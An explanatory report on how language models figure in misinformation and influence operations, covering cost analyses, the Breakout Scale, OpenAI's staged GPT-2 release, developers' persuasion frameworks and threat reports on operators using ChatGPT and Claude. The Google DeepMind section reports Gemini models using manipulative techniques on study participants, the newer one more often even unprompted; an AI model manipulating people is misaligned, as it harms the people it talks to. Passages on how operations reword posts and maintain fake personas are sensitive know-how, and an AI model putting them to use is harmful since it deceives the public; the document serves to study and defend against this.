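# Language models and misinformation, and what their developers say and do about it

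## Misinformation, influence operations and what language models change

Language models are computer systems that take some text, called a prompt, and produce a continuation or a reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. The fluency that makes them good at writing letters and summaries also helps people who want to fake a news site or a crowd of angry voters. Chatbots can also pass on falsehoods that nobody asked for. Developers have warned of such problems since 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, now publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services.

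Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, uses the word in this sense. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what an audience believes or does. Its content may be true, false or mixed, because the deception can lie entirely in who is speaking. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, deliberately left the truth of the message out of their definition.

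In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators, probably staff of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, used invented personas of ordinary Americans to complain on X that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to legitimate news stories on the subject. The claims about electricity prices didn't have to be false for the campaign to deceive people, because the Americans making them were invented. OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs data centres, but even it called the underlying debate legitimate.

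A falsehood can also spread without any known influence operation behind it. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a television host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, about a 90-day pause in tariffs. About two hours later, X users began posting that Trump was considering one. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an account with about 800 followers. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, CNBC discussed it on air, Reuters ran a headline citing CNBC, and traders cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (Michigan Public, 2025). Then the White House denied it. PolitiFact traced the claim to an exaggerated version of Hassett's answer but could not find the source of the supposed headline. It also noted that prices had started to climb two minutes before the first posts. Nobody has ruled out a deliberate hoax, but the events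 can be explained without one.

### How a model writes, and how people reach it

Developers build a language model in two steps. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program has the network predict each next word in an immense amount of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. The second step, fine-tuning, is much cheaper and uses a smaller set of examples, such as instructions and good responses to them. It matters because, after the first step, the network only continues text. Goldstein and colleagues give the example prompt "What is 15 times 37?", to which such a model may well respond with another exam question.

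To produce a reply, the model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, running the same prompt a hundred times can produce a hundred different wordings. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a model whose training ended before COVID-19 would simply make up plausible answers about the disease. Many services now search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt. This helps with recent events, but the reply then depends on the quality of those pages.

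People reach a model in one of three ways, and what the developer can see differs sharply between them. In a chat service such as ChatGPT, users type into a web page or app and the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can examine prompts, replies, uploaded files and connection data. In the data-centre case, OpenAI could see that the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. It could also read the work reports they had uploaded, one of which discussed how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts were coordinated. The developer can't see what happens to the text afterwards, so investigators have to look for it on social media.

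A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send prompts and collect replies automatically, in bulk. The developer can still track use, cap the volume and forbid certain purposes. But if the customer has built an app for other people, the developer doesn't deal directly with whoever is typing. Vetting customers has limited value because, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, many influence-for-hire companies look like ordinary marketing firms, with plenty of legitimate reasons to want a model.

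With open weights, the developer publishes the model's files and anyone can download and run them. The developer then cannot see how people use the model or cut anyone off. This leaves a gap in the public evidence, because threat reports cover what people did on a developer's own service. The gap may be large, since OpenAI says that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines.

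### Actors, behaviour, content

To work out how language models might change influence operations, Goldstein and colleagues used a scheme that the researcher Camille François published in 2019. It divides an operation into actors (who is really behind it), behaviour (techniques such as automated accounts or paid clicks) and content (the messages). The division is useful because one part can be genuine while the others are deceptive.

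OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel, as the centrepiece of a covert campaign. That would make it a front organisation, a seemingly independent body that an operation secretly controls. The actors wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of the language. They also used accounts that posed as everyday users and did little except post the institute's articles. Much of the content was real scholarship, but OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

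In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues described how language models could change the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. They presented these changes as possibilities, not forecasts. Cheaper text could draw in more actors and favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Operations could grow in scale, and tactics that were once too laborious, such as live conversation with individual targets, could become practical. Content could improve most for operators who know little of their target's language or culture. It could also become harder to spot, since investigators had often caught campaigns by their copied-and-pasted posts.

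### Which costs fall and which remain

The economic argument behind those expectations fits in one line. Let $L_h$ be the number of posts a person can write in an hour, $L_r$ the number of machine drafts the same person can review in an hour, and $p$ the share of drafts good enough to use. Getting one usable post then takes $1/p$ drafts on average. If computing costs almost nothing next to wages, the model saves money whenever

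$$\frac{L_r}{L_h} > \frac{1}{p}$$

If only a fifth of the drafts are usable, the operator breaks even by reading five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, which is not hard to do.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of posts written by people with the cost of posts drafted by a language model and reviewed by a person. Reporting on Russian troll operations gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour, or about 44 cents per human-written post. Generating a draft with a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. If a reviewer can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and half the drafts are usable, each draft costs about 9 cents to review and 1 cent to generate. Each usable post then costs about 20 cents, less than half the cost of a human-written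 one. In Musser's full analysis, savings begin when roughly a quarter of drafts are usable and reach 70 per cent for a highly reliable language model.

These are 2023 prices. Computing has become cheaper since then, but that barely changes the total cost because most of it was already wages. Better drafts lower the total a lot, since an operator who trusts the output can stop paying people to review it. At the time, Musser thought full automation was unlikely for most campaigns, except those meant only to distract people, where the quality of any single post hardly matters.

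Language models also make it cheaper to translate text and vary its wording, both of which have caused problems for operators before. Goldstein and colleagues describe a fake news site run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which was exposed when its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. Another Russian group later hired freelancers who didn't know whom they were writing for. Some of them looked into their employer, and that outlet was exposed too. Using a language model would have spared the groups the risks of plagiarism and of hiring outsiders.

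But writing is only part of the cost of an influence operation, as Musser stresses, and for some operations it is not the largest part. Operations also need accounts, and platforms usually require a phone number that can receive a code. Sellers supply these numbers from farms of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge reported in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) that one such verification cost on average 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Verifying an American account thus costs more than ten times as much as a machine-written post, but less than a post written by a human. Verification can also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts through one large seller, only 21 per cent of attempts worked.

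At those prices, the cost of accounts will not stop many operations aimed at Americans or Britons. An audience is harder to get. About ten euros buys some 90,000 fake views of a post, according to earlier research that the Cambridge page cites, but those views do not represent real readers. Credibility is harder still, because a model can't supply the reputation of a professor whose style it imitates. The people behind the Burke Institute had ChatGPT write their promotional posts, but for authority they relied on copied scholarship and a list of supposed experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky.

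*Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) describes an asymmetry between fabrication, which now takes few resources, and verified journalism, which still takes people, time and legal responsibility. Even an influence operation with no audience can use up some of journalists' time and effort.

### The Breakout Scale

An operation can produce a lot of text that few people read, so investigators need a way to measure reach. The usual measure comes from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nimmo argues that outsiders cannot measure whether an operation is changing minds while it is running, because they rarely know what the operators want, they usually arrive late, and political opinions have many causes. They can, however, track how a message spreads. The insertion point is the place where an operation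 first plants the message, and a breakout occurs each time real people carry it into a new community.

| Category | Evidence that puts an operation there | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | Posts on one platform, no spread beyond the community at the insertion point | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or posts on several platforms with no spread | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
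| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media report the message or embed the posts | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake Iranian website, that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats the message | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
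| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the message calls for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of genuine Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll company, had little organic spread in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016 and had fallen back to limited spread on a single platform by late 2019. A high rating also doesn't prove that an operation had an effect. In May 2016 the same company organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which is enough for Category Six. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo also meant the scale to cover rumours with no operation behind them. By its criteria, the tariff rumour reached at least Category Four within minutes, a level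 most operations never reach.

The scale works best for operations designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale misses operations that build relationships inside a community or work through private conversations with an AI. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025 after finding a business that ran fake political personas for paying clients.

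### Three routes to a false belief

That objection matters because social media posts are only one way for a model to spread a falsehood. In the most familiar case, a person asks for a fake article, or for fifty comments in the voices of invented voters, and publishes the result. The person intends the deception, and on a chat service or API the developer at least has a chance to see the request and decline it.

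A model can also generate arguments in response to an individual reader's doubts, in exchanges that may never appear in public. Goldstein and colleagues imagined this through interactive social media personas, email exchanges and fake customer-support chats. A single such conversation could change someone's mind without registering on the Breakout Scale.

A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text or from a page that a search brought into the prompt. Sometimes an attacker planted it there. Wei and colleagues review attacks that place false documents in the collections models search. Models also introduce errors into accurate material. Şimşek notes that Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false notifications issued under the BBC's name. In these cases the user has only asked a question in good faith or read a notification,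 so there is no harmful request to refuse and no abusive account to ban.

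## What developers have warned of since 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for a page or more, and declined to release it in full. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI worried mostly about volume, fearing "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It thought that such models, together with fake images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper.

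OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. About half the samples were reasonable on topics that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In Musser's later cost analysis, a propagandist starts to save money once roughly a quarter of drafts are usable. GPT-2 would have met that threshold on familiar topics if its "reasonable" samples were also good enough for propaganda, which is far from certain.

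### Nearly nine months of staged release

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and published a version about 8 per cent of the size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what to do.

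In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, study the effects between releases, and give selected partners early access to the biggest ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions, and OpenAI reported the scores when it released the full model on 5 November. The table gives each version's size in parameters, or weights.

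| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI drew opposite conclusions in August and November from research on how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. In August, it reported an earlier Cornell result in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the figure partly reflects human selection. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing models. In November, it wrote that credibility scores made it more inclined to release the full model, which scored only slightly higher than the version already public. That was a fair reason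 to release it, but a company that compares each version only with the previous one can end up releasing them all without ever deciding whether the full model is safe.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and the resulting models produced propaganda for each.

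### The charge that the alarm was publicity

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton described that exchange in a February 2019 blog post carried by Zeus News and thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff could have been worried about fake articles, and the company could still have orchestrated the coverage, since the big news stories appeared alongside its announcement.

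Lipton also objected on technical grounds. He considered GPT-2 good mainstream work, an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might have made within a month or two, and he questioned what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He did not dismiss the risk itself, having trained networks in 2015 to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2. The model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors, so eighty processors should be able to train GPT-2 in a month. Renting a server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, which put the total at about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and train the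 model for about $20,000.

A government could easily pay that, and Howard thought a foreign power was the most likely abuser. Small organisations that might build defences often couldn't pay it. But delaying the release by a couple of months would give people time to prepare, much as computer-security researchers warn of a flaw before publishing the details. Howard ended undecided, because releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner and withholding it would leave fewer defences.

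By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that staged release achieved little in this case but thought it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended staged release on similar grounds, saying that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

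So the delay did little to keep the technology from anyone with money, but that doesn't show the warning was insincere. The publicity charge is hard to test, because a company that feared its model and a company that wanted attention could have written much the same announcement. The evidence roughly supports the position of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who applauded the intent but asked whether "all the fanfare was warranted". The institute had itself adopted a staged release for Grover, its model for generating news.

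### The 2023 forecast

In October 2021, OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought 30 experts together for a workshop, which led to a January 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues. They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how they would be used. That would depend on whether ordinary research produced new persuasive abilities as a side effect, whether propagandists fine-tuned their own models (perhaps on data about which posts people engage with), and whether governments or industries agreed not to use models for propaganda.

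Another unknown was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public. OpenAI answered that question when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before the report came out.

The report also covered a wider range of defences than OpenAI had considered in 2019, when the main decision was whether to publish a model. Goldstein and colleagues listed four things a propagandist needs and ways to interfere with each.

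| What a propagandist needs | Examples of mitigations |
|---|---|
| A model that can write realistic text | Build models that are more sensitive to facts; spread "radioactive" data, which leaves detectable traces in models trained on it; restrict data collection; control access to AI hardware |
| Reliable access to the model | Stricter usage rules; new norms about releasing models |
| A way to distribute the text | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together; platforms demand proof that a poster is a real person; bodies that rely on public comments reduce their exposure to misleading AI content; provenance standards spread widely |
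| An audience open to persuasion | Media literacy campaigns; AI tools that help consumers |

They endorsed none of these measures and warned that there was "no silver bullet". Some might be socially unacceptable, others needed technical breakthroughs, and a few could do more harm than good. A developer acting alone can carry out only a few of the measures. It can tighten its own usage rules, for instance, but it can't make a social network check that posts come from real people. Platforms also depend on developers, because a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the developer helps trace the text. GPT-2 had already shown that one company can do little to limit access when others can build the same thing.

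### Testimony and the Munich accord

OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text, in June 2019. By the time its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, the emphasis had moved from the amount of fake text to its effect on individuals. He said models' ability to manipulate and persuade was a significant concern, and spoke of "one-on-one interactive disinformation" with an election due the following year. That October, he predicted on X that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

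On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, TikTok and X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. They made voluntary promises to develop tools against deceptive AI election content, look for it on their platforms and be open about their policies.

The accord covered audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials look like, say or do, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover text, so it excluded both the fake articles OpenAI had feared in 2019 and the persuasive chats Altman had described nine months earlier. The choice is understandable, since a month before the accord, voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary.

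### OpenAI drops persuasion from its main framework

By then some developers were also writing risk frameworks, documents in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and states what it will do if a model develops them. These frameworks matter more than testimony because they can, at least on paper, stop a release.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. Medium persuasion meant text about as effective as ordinary human writing, such as a news article. Critical meant a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in August 2024.

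OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would now track a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave (the Model Spec), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

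OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last is the most likely, since propaganda mostly works slowly and people can answer it. "Net new" is another possibility, since propaganda is old. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for content provenance. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, quoted this argument and found it "entirely unpersuasive". He objected that OpenAI had in mind ordinary, reversible harm, whereas future models might persuade people in ways that were neither ordinary nor reversible.

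Other responses were milder. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments on testing fine-tuned models.

OpenAI stopped setting a level of persuasive ability that would oblige it to hold back a model. The change is easy to miss because OpenAI kept investigating influence operations and restricting political uses, but those measures address what users do with a model.

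In May 2026, OpenAI partly brought back persuasion as a risk category, under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. The definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

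The data-centre campaign is a good argument for this. No test of a model's persuasiveness would have caught it, because the deception lay in its invented people, but OpenAI's investigators could read the operators' files. The argument is weaker when a model persuades one person in a private conversation, because there the danger is its persuasive ability. It fails altogether for models with open weights, such as GPT-2 after November 2019.

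OpenAI wrote the 2026 framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. With it, a company document covers manipulation again, though the Preparedness Framework does not. When OpenAI announced the 2026 framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The level remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. A model reaches it if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings the company has identified as high-stakes, and if this could reasonably lead to severe additional harm compared with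 a world without generative AI.

If a model reached the level, Google DeepMind would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public. The company also recommends protecting the weights against theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups other than states. It chose not to recommend stricter security because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI probably used similar reasoning to remove a category, whereas Google DeepMind used it to decide how strong a safeguard should be.

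The level is still exploratory, and Google DeepMind has leeway in applying it. When judging the remaining risk, the company may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, found the new version an improvement overall but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgment with limited external accountability.

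Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one round of tests on 610 people in Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some chatted with a model that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers recorded each person's opinion as a number before and after. To test behaviour as well as stated belief, they also checked whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

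Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near its alert threshold, the point at which it would look more closely. The report doesn't state the threshold, so outsiders can't judge how close the results came.

The flashcard comparison has another limitation. Unlike flashcards, a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, so some of its advantage may come from ordinary argument rather than manipulation. For this reason, Google DeepMind also counted how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade, but was no more persuasive in this experiment.

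King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced a larger set of nine studies by Google DeepMind, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered topics such as investment decisions and preferences among dietary supplements. The models were least effective at manipulating participants on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. This is a problem for assigning a model a single capability level, because a reassuring result about supplements is little evidence about elections. King also cautioned that people's behaviour in a laboratory study does not necessarily predict their behaviour outside it.

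### xAI, Anthropic, Meta and the European code

xAI, the developer of Grok, describes the danger in stronger terms than Google DeepMind does and tests for it with far less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could serve "large-scale disinformation campaigns or erode societal epistemology", meaning a society's ability to work out what is true. The only manipulation test it reports is MakeMeSay, a game devised at OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it.

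In a game that involves tricking a small model, a version of Grok 3 Mini, into saying a word, Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI called the benchmark particularly simple and inferred from the poor result that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But a model could easily be bad at this game and good at changing a voter's mind.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for persuasion. That gap matters more for Meta than it would for other developers, because Meta had published the weights of its Llama models and so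 could not rely on monitoring to catch misuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess their most advanced models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through methods such as persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The target may be a large population or a few important decision-makers.

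OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta declined to sign. The four risks in OpenAI's 2026 framework match those in the code, so the code is the most plausible reason that manipulation came back. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation also shows that a company can name the risk, as the code requires, without setting a capability level at which it would act.

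### Too much alarm, or too little

The warnings have changed since GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI worried about large volumes of cheap text, and by 2023 Altman was talking about persuasion in private conversation. More recent concerns are organised campaigns, including state-linked ones, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In the influence business that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, the operators had Claude decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. King listed agents among the topics Google DeepMind would study next. Concern about state actors goes back at least to 2019, when Howard named a foreign power as the most likely abuser of GPT-2 the day after its announcement.

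The argument that companies exaggerate the risks rests mainly on that first episode, when OpenAI withheld a model that others soon rebuilt, then released it and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Developers also have a commercial reason to describe their products as dangerously capable. But OpenAI's main error was overestimating what withholding the model would achieve. The misuse it warned of came later, and the companies' threat reports now document it.

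The companies' frameworks support the opposite complaint, that companies now understate the danger, better than their public statements do. OpenAI and xAI describe manipulation as a serious risk, yet OpenAI has set no level of persuasive ability that would block a release, and xAI bases its reassurance on a word-game test. Google DeepMind has defined a level and tests on people, but it keeps the decisive judgment internal.

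Whether this amounts to understatement depends on how models cause harm. For operations that post in bulk through fake accounts, better arguments may add little, because accounts and audiences are harder to get than text. OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense there. If the greater danger lies in long private conversations, developers should measure persuasive ability before release, and OpenAI was wrong to drop it from its main framework. Google DeepMind found that both its models outperformed flashcards, which is a reason to keep measuring even though the newer model did no better than the older one.

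## How an operation uses a model, from source text to fake accounts

Much of what is known about how operations use models comes from developers' monitoring of their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Their operators included Russian state-media staff, Iranian propaganda officials, members of an exiled opposition movement, marketing firms and one person in rural Bangladesh. The report gives much more detail about how the operations produced content than about how readers responded.

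A complete operation involves choosing a message, writing or rewriting the text, translating it, inventing authors, posting, replying to people and reporting to whoever is paying. A model helps a lot with some of these jobs and hardly at all with others.

### Choosing a line

Operators usually decide what to say before they use a model. The operator of a Kenyan network gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags to turn into posts. One message praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs.

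Larger organisations also used Claude for planning. Operators at three Iranian state-aligned institutions had it write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and databases of targets, work that would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates kept a file of standing instructions about dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood and gave it to Claude in hundreds of sessions, so nobody had to explain the aim again.

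Anyone who reads an operation's written plans may learn who is behind it. The Iranian operators hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and their own roles in conversation with Claude.

### Writing, rewriting and translating

An operation can produce text most easily by rewriting existing material. The operator gives the model a published article and specifies the slant, length and audience, and the model returns much the same facts in different words. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, did this with Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and the opposition's social media posts. The resulting Russian-language articles ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated them, so one claim seemed to have several independent sources.

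For social media, the operator asks the model for many versions of one message. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time and told it to make them look spontaneous. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains why this is useful. People are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and earlier campaigns exploited it by posting the same message from many accounts. Rewording the message lets a campaign repeat the claim without posting duplicates that could expose it.

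To translate, the operator asks the model to reply in another language. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of the data-centre campaign asked for posts in English and Chinese and targeted both Americans and Chinese people living abroad. The Iranian operators worked in six languages, including Urdu and Malay, and planned to expand to twenty.

Making a text sound local is harder. A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to write in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español, but a presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised the work. An operator without such a colleague can now publish in a language that nobody on the team reads, but the team won't notice if a post sounds wrong.

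Other mistakes get published for the same reason. DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, published articles with the model's notes to its operators still attached. One note was that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as the operators had asked. Sometimes the model flags a problem and the human editor removes the warning. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

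### Inventing the authors

An operation needs bylines for its articles and accounts for its posts. A language model can invent a persona's name, life story and writing style, and an image generator can produce the face. The operator then gives the model the same description for every post, which keeps the persona's age, job and politics consistent.

Real identities are more useful than invented ones when the audience is small and expert. The operator linked to the UAE built a front organisation by copying the identity of a real Swiss group, and published state-written human-rights reports under its name. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, and specified that neither speech should mention the UAE.

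A borrowed name is also easy to check, because its owner can deny the connection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that UNICEF denied being a partner of the Burke Institute, which was at the centre of the Russian campaign OpenAI exposed in 2026.

### Posting, replying and reporting

Posting depends least on the model, because ordinary software can publish the posts once the accounts exist. Some operators also need a deal with a broadcaster, which people have to arrange. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had founded. The operation also got its material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

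Replying is harder for a model because it has to answer what a stranger has just written while staying in character and keeping to the operation's message. Replies can also be aimed at automated detectors, some of which use the comments under a story to judge whether it is false. Wei and colleagues review studies in which generated comments misled these detectors.

Operators tried to look ordinary at every stage. They asked Claude to remove signs of machine writing from their text, gave new accounts time to build up a history, and stripped identifying data from files. These measures disguise individual posts and accounts much better than they disguise coordination. On 4 June 2026, accounts in the UAE-linked network posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag, which was a sign of coordination however natural each account looked.

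The last step is to report results to the client or boss. The UAE-linked operator had Claude prepare briefs for senior officials. In the Central African Republic, operators also used Claude for personnel work. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and after the operators had scored their staff's articles, it recommended whom to keep or dismiss. Reports to clients deserve suspicion because the contractor chooses the figures and the client often can't check them.

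### The LKM network

In one of the nine cases, Anthropic traced a single Claude account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators registered about 70 news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each a matching X account, and added more than 250 accounts to comment on the articles. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but the journalists named on them did not exist. Many of the commenters had AI-generated faces.

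The operators used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others by real journalists. In every prompt, they asked for a fixed, machine-readable format with exact character limits, so that software could publish the article without anyone laying out a page. They also asked each time for three or four links to other pages on the site, to raise it in search results.

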